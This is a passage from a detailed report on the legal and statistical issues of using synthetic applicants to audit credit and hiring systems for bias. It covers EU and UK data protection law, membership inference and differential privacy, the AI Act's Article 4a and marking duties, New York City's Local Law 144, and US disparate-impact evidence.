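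The auditor should not report a figure for a group with too few real people in it. She should set the minimum group size before seeing any results, and state how many real people each omitted group had, so that readers don't take a missing figure to mean that the system passed. She can still use matched pairs to test whether the system reacts to signs that an applicant is Black, female, older or disabled, or any combination of these, because that test doesn't depend on how many such people apply.

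## When synthetic applicants count as personal data

Most generators are trained on the records of people who applied for a loan or a job and did not expect their data to be used for testing. The resulting synthetic set is most likely to reveal information about applicants with unusual combinations of traits, who are also hard to represent accurately.

The main law protecting personal data in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has kept a very similar law. Both define *personal data* as information about a living person who has been or could be identified. The law can apply at three points, and whether it does may differ from one to the next.

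| Question | Usual answer under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Does making the set involve processing personal data? | Yes, if the generator learns from real people's records |
| Is the trained generator personal data? | Only if someone could realistically get a person's data out of it |
| Are the synthetic applicants personal data? | It depends on the records and on who holds them |

### Learning from real applications

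A lender that trains a generator on its applicants' files is processing personal data, even if the resulting records are perfectly anonymous (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026, *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*). The lender could avoid this by using only information that doesn't concern identifiable people, such as published census tables.

Otherwise it needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds. Consent is one of them, but it is valid only if people can freely refuse, and someone who needs a loan or a job may not feel able to. If some groups refuse more often than others, the generator will also learn from unrepresentative data.

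Many private lenders would probably rely on *legitimate interests* instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, describes a three-step test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The lender must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. It must need the data and have no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose. And the applicants' interests and rights must not outweigh that interest.

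Checking a scoring system for discrimination should easily pass the first step, but the second is harder. The lender should be able to explain why published statistics wouldn't be enough, and why the generator needs 50 columns if the scoring system reads only 12. At the third step, it helps that applicants benefit from a fair system and that few people need to see their files. Applicants also have a right to object, and objections could skew the file just as refusals of consent could. Using data about race, health and some other sensitive subjects requires a further legal justification.

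The GDPR also limits the reuse of data for a new purpose. People gave their details to get a loan, so the lender has to show that making a test set is compatible with that purpose. Relevant factors include how closely the purposes are connected, how sensitive the data are and what could happen to the people concerned. Testing the system that decided on their applications is closely connected to the original purpose, but selling the generator to other lenders is not. The EDPB expects developers to explain such plans in some detail, including whether they will use a model internally or sell it.

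In 2014, the EDPB's predecessor advised that anonymising data can be compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, if the method reliably produces anonymous information. A lender whose generator leaks personal data may therefore also be unable to argue that training the generator was compatible with that purpose.

Each party's duties depend on whether it decides why and how the data are used. The lender normally does, which makes it the *controller*. A vendor that trains a generator only as the lender instructs is a *processor* and needs a contract that says so. If the vendor also uses the files to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground. An auditor who receives real files and decides how to use them will usually be a controller too, even if she follows Yuan and Wang's proposal and deletes them as soon as she has made a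 synthetic copy.

Applicants' privacy is better protected if the lender trains the generator and sends the auditor only the output. But a lender that makes its own test set could build one that hides a disparity. As a compromise, the auditor can write the code and watch it run on the lender's computers, so that she controls the method while the files stay with the lender.

### Telling applicants

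The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar transfer of data in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in *pseudonymised* form, meaning Deloitte could not tell who had written them without extra information. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about the transfer.

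The court ruled that pseudonymised data may be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people they relate to, but not for a recipient that can't. However, the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte could do so later.

The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data the same way. A lender that plans to send coded applications to a vendor should therefore tell the applicants, even if the vendor could never identify them.

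### Who counts as identifiable

Under the GDPR, whether data is personal depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, by the controller or by another person. How likely a means is to be used depends on the cost and time it would take and the technology available. A purely theoretical possibility of identification does not make data personal.

The 2014 advice divides the risk into three parts. Suppose a lender's file includes a 61-year-old harbour pilot with seven children.

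- *Singling out* means isolating one person's record. A synthetic applicant with his age, job and number of children would probably be based on him.
- *Linking* means connecting records about the same person. A colleague might match the synthetic applicant to a staff directory.
- *Inference* means working out something unknown about him, such as that he defaulted on a loan.

If none of these is possible, the data may count as anonymous. If any is possible, the holder has to examine the risk of identification thoroughly.

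Inference needs careful interpretation because a useful test set should reveal patterns. If it shows that harbour pilots usually repay their loans, someone could make a good guess about a pilot who never applied. Ganev and De Cristofaro count inference as a breach of privacy only when the synthetic data reveal significantly more about a person because his record was in the source file. This distinction is sensible because otherwise any accurate statistic about pilots would be a breach.

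The EDPB is updating the 2014 advice. Under its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data can be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) describes two routes to anonymity: the information doesn't "relate" to an individual, or it doesn't concern anyone identifiable. The first route could matter if an invented applicant resembles a real person by chance. The EDPB invited comments until 30 October 2026, so the final guidelines may differ.

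Under this approach, the same synthetic set could be personal data for the lender, which can compare it with the original files, but anonymous for an auditor who can't. If she publishes the set, though, she has to consider everyone who might download it, including people who know the harbour pilot, so publishing a set can be unlawful even when using it for an audit is lawful.

The EU has not changed its definition of personal data, although the European Commission proposed to do so in November 2025. Under the proposal, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, the GDPR would have applied only to organisations actually able to re-identify the person. The IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reported that a draft by member states removed the change in February 2026. The position they agreed in October also keeps the existing definition,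 according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They then had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the final law could still differ.

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asks whether the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote". It recommends imagining a *motivated intruder*, a competent person with reasonable resources trying to identify someone. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that the ICO applies this test whatever technology produced the data, so calling a dataset synthetic doesn't exempt it.

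### Whether the trained generator is personal data

A generator can contain personal data even if no name or complete record is visible in it. The EDPB says a model's parameters may have "absorbed" information about the people in its training data. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance that someone could obtain any of those people's data, by extracting it from the model or by querying it, is insignificant.

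Whether synthetic applicants count as personal data depends partly on the type of generator. SMOTE works by blending the original records, so anyone who receives a working copy also receives those records. A Bayesian network stores only probabilities, but these can be just as revealing. If its table gives harbour pilots with seven children a 100% chance of default, and the original file contained only one such pilot, the table reveals that he defaulted. Adding noise to the counts would make that inference much less certain.

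The privacy risk also depends on how much access people have to the generator. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, vendors in the industry's early years typically produced a single synthetic dataset and discarded the generator. Many now let customers query the generator directly, produce as many datasets as they like and ask for particular kinds of people. An auditor can use this to get more records from a small group, but an attacker could use it to request 10,000 harbour pilots with seven children and study what they have in common.

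A regulator assessing a claim of anonymity will look at the generator's design, how its developer tested it and what records the developer kept. The EDPB warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If the developer can't show that its measures worked, the regulator may find that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule. In 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, similarly recommended that developers test whether someone could extract personal data from a model, and that they document the results.

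An auditor who licenses a generator from a vendor should also ask where the training data came from. If the generator still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the auditor to check that the developer obtained and used those data lawfully.

### A membership inference attack

*Membership inference* is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in the source file. For someone who applied to a lender that specialises in people with heavy debts, that fact alone could be damaging. Suppose the harbour pilot's employer knows his age, job and number of children and wants to know whether he applied. In a common form of the attack, the employer would take these steps:

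1. Collect records of similar people, for example from a public dataset, and find out which type of generator the lender used.
2. Train 100 generators on samples of those records with the pilot added, and another 100 on samples without him.
3. Produce a synthetic set from each generator and count how many sets contain someone very like him.
4. Look for such a person in the lender's synthetic set and compare the result with those counts.

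Suppose 80 of the 100 generators that saw the pilot's record produce someone like him, but only 5 of the others do, and the lender's set does contain such a person. If the employer originally thought there was a 10% chance that he had applied, the chance is now

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

The attack would reveal almost nothing about an ordinary applicant. If 52 of the generators trained with her record produce someone like her, and so do 50 of an equal number trained without it, an attacker who sees such a person in the output would raise a 10% estimate that her record was used to only 10.4%.

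An attack's average success rate can hide a serious risk to a few people. If an attacker is right 90% of the time about 10 unusual people and 50% of the time about 990 ordinary ones, the average is 50.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant for every person, so a developer should report how well an attack works on the most exposed people.

The attacker in this example knows a lot, and a regulator might decide that few people would have the skill or motive to carry out such an attack. Ganev and De Cristofaro use membership inference to test for linking, but they stress that it doesn't cover every way of linking records. They also don't propose a success rate above which data become personal, because that depends on the circumstances.

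### Why a low count of near-copies proves little

Many developers check privacy by looking for synthetic records that are too similar to real ones. They keep some real records out of training, then measure how close each synthetic record and each held-out record is to its nearest training record. The synthetic set passes if its records are no closer to the training records than the held-out records are.

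This check can miss the people most at risk because it usually relies on an average or on the *5th percentile*, the distance below which the closest 5% of records fall. In a set of 1,000 synthetic applicants, 20 could be near-copies of unusual people without changing the 5th percentile.

Ganev and De Cristofaro construct an extreme example in which the synthetic set contains slightly altered copies of three unusual training records, along with 70 identical records from the middle of the distribution. The set passes the check because the copies make up only 4% of it. In another example, the synthetic set is an exact copy of the real records that the developer had set aside. Releasing it would publish all of those people's data, but it also passes because the check only looks for copies of the training records.

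A set can also leak information without containing near-copies. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe an attack in which someone who already knew part of the training data used a synthetic table to deduce an unknown attribute with up to 95% probability. The attacker can combine many accurate counts until only a few values remain possible for one person.

The check can reveal information about the real records, because its score depends on them. An attacker who can run it repeatedly can see how the score changes from one synthetic set to the next. In an earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro used such scores to reconstruct 78% to 100% of the unusual records in their training data. An auditor doesn't need repeated access to the check, so the lender should not offer it.

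Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading vendors still use only these checks to measure privacy. In *Position*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) compared the privacy claims of seven commercial tools and found that only one, from DataCebo, explicitly offered differential privacy with a stated epsilon. MOSTLY AI offered differential privacy as an option but cited security certificates as verification. Those certificates show that a company handles data securely, not that its synthetic records are anonymous.

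Zhao and colleagues also used an automated search to examine papers from three major AI conferences in 2024 and 2025. Among the papers at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning that used synthetic data, only a small minority supported statements about privacy with a formal guarantee or a test against attackers. This is weaker evidence about synthetic applicants, because the search included many kinds of data and some papers may have mentioned privacy only in passing. At another of the three conferences, nearly every paper mentioned privacy, largely because the organisers required an ethics statement.

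### What differential privacy settles

Differential privacy limits how much a membership inference attack can reveal. The table shows the maximum confidence an attacker could reach that a person's record was in the training data, starting from 10% and assuming δ is negligible.

| Epsilon | Highest chance after the attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 10 | 99.96% |

With an epsilon of 1, the harbour pilot's employer could not have reached 64% with any attack. Real attacks usually achieve much less than these theoretical limits.

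Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that differential privacy, properly applied, can reduce all three identification risks enough for the generator and its output to count as anonymous. The evidence supports this when epsilon is small, but regulators have not agreed on how small it must be. Many organisations use values between 1 and 20, and a lender at the upper end of that range shouldn't assume its data are anonymous just because it used the technique. The EDPB treats differential privacy as an important factor but not a conclusive one.

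The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If it protects each application separately and someone has applied five times, an epsilon of 1 becomes 5 for that person, and the limit in the table rises from 23% to 94%. A lender should therefore group each person's applications together before training the generator. Retraining every year on some of the same people adds to their privacy loss. Software mistakes can also weaken the guarantee, and Ganev and De Cristofaro note that even carefully reviewed programs have contained subtle ones.

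Even with a perfect privacy guarantee, the lender needs a legal ground for using the real applications and must tell applicants about that use. Someone could still use accurate patterns in the data against a whole group.

### American privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend on the state and the industry. State privacy laws usually exclude *deidentified* data, which nobody can reasonably link to a person. The holder typically has to promise not to re-identify anyone and require recipients of the data to do the same.

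In 2024 Utah added synthetic data to its legal definition of deidentified data. Zhao and colleagues cite Utah as part of a trend towards treating synthetic data as non-personal if they lack direct identifiers, regardless of what an attacker could infer from them. This reading may overstate what Utah's law allows. The law defines synthetic data as data that come from an algorithm or statistical model and do not contain personal data, and it counts anything reasonably linkable to an identifiable person as personal data. A near-copy of the harbour pilot's record could therefore fall outside the exemption.

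The provision will rarely matter for an audit of lending or hiring, because Utah's privacy law already exempts job applicants' data and financial institutions covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. California's law does cover job applicants. Under its stricter test for deidentified data, a business must not reasonably be able to use the data to infer information about a particular person.

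The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act restricts how financial institutions share personal information about consumers, including people whose loan applications they refused. Its rules exclude information that doesn't identify a consumer, and give the example of data without names, addresses or account numbers. Synthetic applicants have no real identifiers of this kind, so a lender would have a good argument that it can share them. The rules also let a lender share real records with its auditors without first giving consumers a chance to opt out. It is less clear whether this covers someone who audits an algorithm for discrimination, particularly if the lender did not hire her.

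### Privacy gains and lost protection

Synthetic data can improve privacy in practice while weakening people's legal protection. *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI* (Lee, 2025) emphasises the practical gains, describing a bank where even employees struggled to access financial data because of privacy and security concerns. Synthetic records could make such data easier to use and let several banks combine what they know about fraud without exchanging their customers' records.

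The attacks on synthetic tables show that a commentator cited by Lee is too optimistic in calling it "virtually impossible" to recover personal data from synthetic records. Lee acknowledges that the risk grows as synthetic records become more like real ones. Even an imperfect synthetic set will usually expose people less than emailing 50,000 real loan applications to an auditor, though it may expose them more than using published statistics.

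The legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey argue that synthetic data can reduce the risk of identification but also take people outside the protection of privacy law once the data no longer count as personal (summarised in Strandburg, Cofone and Tilmes, 2025, *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*). For example, a lender could use an anonymous synthetic set to learn that people in a certain neighbourhood often default, and then charge everyone there more. This would harm a resident who had never applied for a loan, but he could not point to any misuse of his own record in the synthetic set.

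Strandburg and colleagues agree, and argue that the law should focus on the harm data could cause, not only on whether someone can identify a person in them. Gal and Lynskey themselves caution that extending privacy law to all such data could make the law too broad. For a test set, a contract could deal with much of the problem by letting the auditor and lender use the records only to test for discrimination, not to set prices or find customers.

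A more serious accusation is that companies can use synthetic data to get round consent. Whitney and Norman make this case in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, according to Ganev and De Cristofaro. A company could train a generator on data that people never agreed to share, then build a product from the synthetic records and hide where the data came from. This would make enforcement harder for the US Federal Trade Commission, which has ordered companies to delete models built from improperly obtained data. In 2021, for example, it required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed from its users' photos.

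European law leaves a similar gap. The EDPB says that if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later use, as long as that use involves no personal data. A regulator can still penalise the company for the original misuse, but the company might keep the benefit of it.

An auditor could use such a generator without knowing it. She should ask the vendor for a written record of whose data it used, on what legal ground and for what purpose, and keep it with the test set. If the vendor can't provide one, she should use a different generator, because she also needs to know who was in the source file to judge whether the synthetic applicants represent the right population.

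## Laws that permit or favour synthetic data in bias testing

An auditor can't compare outcomes between ethnic groups without knowing each applicant's ethnicity, and the law often restricts who may collect that information. Goodman's *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* describes this as a double bind for job applicants. They have to disclose private information and let the employer keep it before anyone can check the outcomes of hiring software. If they refuse, the software may go on learning in ways that make bias worse.

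An auditor can give synthetic applicants any ethnicity or disability without asking real people for that information. The EU's AI Act mentions synthetic data in its rules on bias testing, and New York City law allows synthetic test data in some audits of hiring software. But neither law guarantees that synthetic applicants resemble real ones.

### Rules against asking

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of *special category data* unless an exception applies. These are data about ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Sex and age are not on the list, so a lender that compares men with women needs only an ordinary legal ground under the GDPR.

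A lender probably can't avoid Article 9 by inferring applicants' ethnicity from their surnames instead of asking for it. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that information can fall under Article 9 if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, the inferred ethnicities would be special category data.

One exception is explicit consent, but applicants may feel pressured to give it or may refuse, as described earlier. Another covers uses in the "substantial public interest", but only if EU or national law provides for them. A private lender in the EU therefore needs a specific law that lets it use ethnicity to look for bias.

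In the United States, Regulation B bars lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex for most credit other than home loans, except in some tests of their own compliance. For home loans, they have to ask. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking most applicants about disabilities before making a job offer.

None of these rules stops an auditor from inventing a car-loan applicant's race, but she still needs a realistic link between race and finances. Public mortgage records include race and income, so a generator could learn the link from them. But those records omit credit scores, and people who apply for mortgages differ from people who apply for car loans.

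### The exception in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most software for screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness or deciding university admissions. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A software company that sells a CV screener is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

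Article 10(5) of the original Act let providers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) moved this provision to a new Article 4a. Anyone relying on Article 4a must meet six conditions in addition to the GDPR's rules.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| (a) | Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively |
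| (b) | Technical limits on reuse, with up-to-date security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation |
| (c) | Strict, documented controls on who has access |
| (d) | No transfer to other parties, and no access for them |
| (e) | Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first |
| (f) | A written record of why the data were strictly necessary and why other data would not do |

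The new article also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems. An employer that uses a CV screener can now rely on the article, whereas before only the screener's maker could. The article permits these firms to test for bias but doesn't require them to.

The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities responded to the draft by recommending that it keep the requirement that such uses be strictly necessary. The final law applies that standard to everyone it covers. It also declares that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest, which connects Article 4a to the exception in the GDPR.

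Condition (d) is a serious obstacle for outside auditors. An independent auditor is usually neither the provider nor the deployer, so she can't rely on Article 4a in her own right. If a lender hires her, it could argue that she acts on its behalf and so is not an "other party", but the Act doesn't define that term. The lender can reduce the risk by keeping the ethnicity data on its own computers and giving her only the results or an anonymous synthetic set.

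Training a generator on applicants' ethnicity is a use of special category data, so it has to meet the same conditions. The lender would need to explain why it can't run the test on the real records. Its best argument may be that an outsider couldn't otherwise check the result.

Condition (e) makes it harder to repeat an audit. If the lender deletes its ethnicity data after fixing a bias and updates its scoring system a year later, it can't run the old test again. A synthetic copy could stand in for the deleted data if it is truly anonymous, but the lender has to validate the copy before it deletes the originals.

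### Whether the Act recommends synthetic data

Condition (a) of Article 10(5) restricted the use of real sensitive data, and Article 4a keeps the same wording. The condition mentions synthetic data, along with anonymised data, as an example of an alternative, but does not suggest that synthetic data are generally good enough for bias testing. Saldivar and colleagues overstate the provision when they write that it "explicitly recommends" synthetic data as a primary option for avoiding the use of personal data.

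Article 4a does not let a firm use real data on ethnicity if synthetic data would be effective for bias testing. This condition doesn't apply to a firm that tests only for differences by sex or age, since those aren't special category data.

A firm that wants to use real data must show that synthetic data fall short. Condition (f) requires it to record its reasons, and the GDPR separately requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. A firm that uses synthetic data doesn't have to prove under Article 4a that real data would have been worse.

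This burden can be circular. The most direct way to show that a synthetic set gives the wrong impact ratio is to compare it with real applicants of known ethnicity, but the firm needs permission to use the ethnicity data before it can make that comparison.

A firm could get round the problem by showing that its existing data can't settle the question. Suppose a lender combines its own files with census tables and calculates every impact ratio consistent with both. If the possible ratios run from 0.55 to 1.20, the lender has shown, without using any applicant's ethnicity, that it can't determine from these sources whether the system meets the four-fifths threshold. It could also cite experiments on public datasets, such as the one in which Yuan and Wang's synthetic records reduced a gap from 19 percentage points to one.

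The Act doesn't define "effectively", and whether synthetic data is enough may depend on what the firm finds. If a synthetic set gives an impact ratio clearly below 0.80, the firm has detected a problem without any real ethnicity data. If the margin of error leaves the result in doubt, the firm has a stronger case for using real data. A sensible approach is therefore to start with synthetic applicants and collect sensitive data only for the groups and questions that remain unresolved.

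### Which dates apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed most of the duties that matter for an audit, but not the permission to use sensitive data.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use special category data | 2 August 2026, for providers of high-risk systems | Already in force, for providers and deployers |
| Duties for high-risk lending, hiring and admissions systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
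| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

Article 4a, which contains the permission, belongs to a chapter that has applied since 2 February 2025, but the amendment that added the article took effect only on 27 July 2026. A recital, which explains the law's purpose, indicates that the early date was deliberate, so that providers could prepare for the later duties. It is unclear whether the article could justify a test that a firm ran before July 2026.

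From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for possible biases. Their training and test data will have to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. A provider that tests a CV screener on synthetic applicants will therefore need evidence that these applicants resemble the people who will apply.

This requirement may not cover an audit after launch. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation before a system goes on the market or into service. An outside auditor who examines the screener a year later should still meet the same standard.

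Many older systems will also be exempt from the duties for a while. If a provider put a CV screener on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

### Whether generated applicants need a mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The rule is meant mainly for content that could mislead people, but it may also apply to generated CVs, since they are text.

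In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) call systems that generate synthetic datasets a "standard case" of Article 50(2). They acknowledge that the law is unclear about whether training data need the same labels as content for the public. They wrote before the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines, which narrow the rule.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty doesn't cover short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters. It also excludes output that passes only between machines without any human seeing it, and output that stays within a closed product-development process. A further narrow exemption covers some business-to-business uses.

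Most tables of loan applicants will probably fall outside the duty. A row of incomes, savings and postcodes is hardly "text" in the ordinary sense, and an auditor can feed the rows straight into the lender's system without anyone reading them. The case for an exemption weakens if people do read the records, or if the table includes long written answers, such as an applicant's reasons for wanting a loan.

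Synthetic CVs are more likely to need marking. If an auditor uses a commercial language model to write 2,000 CVs, the model's provider has the duty to mark them. An auditor who builds her own generator and puts it into service under her own name could be a provider too. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which should cover many academic auditors but not a consultancy that sells audits.

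Schmitt and colleagues interpret Article 50(2) as requiring a label that people can understand as well as one for machines. The European Commission's account of the provision mentions only machine-readable marks that make the content detectable. The European Commission (2026) confirms in its guidelines on Article 50 that marks people can't see, such as metadata and watermarks, can be suitable for this duty.

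Even an invisible watermark could invalidate an audit. If a screener rejects any CV that carries an AI watermark, both CVs in every matched pair fail, and the measured gap between groups is zero however the screener treats real applicants. Schmitt and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, where a model may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the content. They suggest that providers supply one version of the data for machines and another for people. It isn't clear that an unmarked version would comply with the law, so an auditor should at least check whether the system under test reacts to the mark.

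### New York City's rules on test data

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must check each tool for bias no more than a year before its use. The city has enforced this rule since July 2023. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law does not require audits to cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio.

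The city's rules normally require *historical data* from employers' actual use of the tool. Several employers can pool their records, but an employer can rely on an audit of other employers' records only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. The city doesn't let auditors infer missing race or sex, so they can't use surnames and addresses to do so, as American lenders do.

An auditor may use *test data* if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The rules define test data as any data that isn't historical, so synthetic CVs qualify. The employer must publish a summary of the results that explains why the auditor didn't use historical data and how the auditor generated or obtained the test data. The rules don't require the test data to resemble the employer's applicants.

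This creates a poor incentive by discouraging employers from asking applicants about their race. An employer that collects this information has to publish what happened to its real applicants, but one that never asks will lack usable historical data, however many people it has screened, and can argue that it needs test data instead.

### What FairNow's impact ratio measures

The company FairNow sells audits of this kind. According to the OECD case study *FairNow*, the company generates CVs from templates for a range of jobs, specialisms and levels of seniority, then adds details that suggest a particular race and gender. The CVs are identical in everything that bears on the candidate's ability to do the job, so the company attributes any difference in scores to the demographic details.

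With synthetic data, a developer can test its tool before any employer uses it, and employers don't have to send real applicants' files to an outside company. FairNow has also used this method to test a recruitment company's AI for bias by disability and gender identity, two categories that Local Law 144 doesn't cover.

However, an impact ratio from these CVs measures something different from one based on historical data. Suppose 50% of the men and 40% of the women who apply for a job have the required qualifications. The screener selects 60% of the qualified men, 54% of the qualified women and nobody else.

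| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants | 30% | 21.6% | 0.72 |
| CVs with equal qualifications, half of them qualified | 30% | 27% | 0.90 |

The ratio of 0.90 measures how signs that an applicant is a woman affect the screener's results. The ratio of 0.72 also includes the difference in qualifications, since 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. An employer could publish either number as its impact ratio under Local Law 144, depending on which data its auditor used. A jobseeker comparing two employers' websites might conclude that the one reporting 0.90 treats women better, even though both use the same screener on similar applicants.

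According to the case study, the CVs reflect the employer's candidate pool. They can reflect its mix of jobs and seniority levels, but not how qualifications differ between groups, because every group gets the same qualifications. FairNow acknowledges that its CVs may be less varied than real ones and may lag behind changes in who applies, but it doesn't list equal qualifications as a limitation. The case study gives no impact ratios.

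The city's formula causes another problem when a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, because the same bias can produce very different impact ratios depending on the templates. The auditor has to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose a screener deducts one point from every woman, and the auditor tests it with ten templates, each in a male and a female version. If the male versions score 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95, both versions of the top five templates score above the median, and the impact ratio is 1.00. If all ten male versions score 75, every man is above the median and every woman is below it, so the ratio is 0.

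The deduction is the same in both cases, and only the spacing of the scores differs. An auditor who uses matched CVs should therefore publish the average difference within pairs as well as the ratio the city requires, and state prominently that the groups have equal qualifications by design.

### Evidence on compliance

Few employers seem to publish audits of any kind. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators examine 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because an employer can decide that its software doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply, and outsiders can't easily check that judgment.

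The city's enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Because the city does so little to check whether audits exist, it is unlikely to catch an employer whose test data are unrealistic.

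### California and the United Kingdom

Under California civil rights rules in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, can be relevant when someone accuses an employer of discriminating through an automated system. The factors include the quality, scope and recency of the testing, its results and how the employer responded. California doesn't require employers to use a particular kind of test data, so an employer could point to a test on synthetic applicants. It would then have to defend how realistic they were, and should therefore keep the test set and a record of how it was made.

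British law gives firms more freedom to use real data than EU law does. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets them use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation where this is necessary to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. A lender can't use this permission to make decisions about particular people, and it must stop using a person's data this way if they object in writing. The Act doesn't mention synthetic data. But if a synthetic set would work just as well, the lender will struggle to show that it needs the real data, so in practice the result may be close to the EU's.

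The FCA, which regulates British lenders, has published two reports by its Synthetic Data Expert Group, whose 21 members come from industry, universities and other organisations. In the 2024 report, the group recommends judging synthetic data on privacy, fidelity and usefulness for the task, and warns that improving one can weaken another. In an audit, synthetic data is useful if it keeps the audit error small.

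The 2024 report discusses credit scoring under bias mitigation, where developers alter training data to make a model fairer. A lender shouldn't reuse data altered this way to test its model, because the changes could hide a disparity.

The group's second report, *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (FCA, 2025), advises firms to check both the original and the synthetic data for bias, and to consider whether the generation method could make it worse. It also suggests that firms ask at the start whether synthetic data are the best solution, and record their assumptions and compromises at every stage. A lender that lawfully holds real records could apply this to an audit by publishing the impact ratios from both the real and the synthetic records.

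These reports have little legal weight. Each carries a disclaimer that it is not FCA guidance and doesn't imply compliance with data protection law. When the FCA consulted the industry in 2022, 31% of respondents said it should produce guidelines, standards or a governance framework for synthetic data. The expert group's second and final report offers principles for firms to consider but no numerical standard for how accurate a synthetic test set must be.

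## Synthetic applicants as evidence, and the legality of submitting them

An impact ratio from invented applicants is useful in court only if it helps to prove something about real ones. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* describes the steps in an American disparate-impact case about hiring. The rejected applicant must first identify a specific neutral practice and show that it has a statistically significant impact on a protected group. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would meet its needs without a significant impact.

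A synthetic audit helps most with the first step, because it can isolate one practice, such as a CV score, from the other factors that affect who gets the job. It can also help with the third, because an auditor can run the same applicants through two versions of a screener and compare the ratios. It helps little with the second, because invented applicants never do the job.

### The relevant pool

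The choice of target population can change an impact ratio, and American courts have rules about that choice. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a school district near St Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. The Supreme Court held that the district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market, but the two sides disagreed about whether that market included St Louis. Over two years the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black.

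| Labour market | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 |
| County only | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 |

The Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious, so the choice of pool could decide the case. It sent the question back to the trial court.

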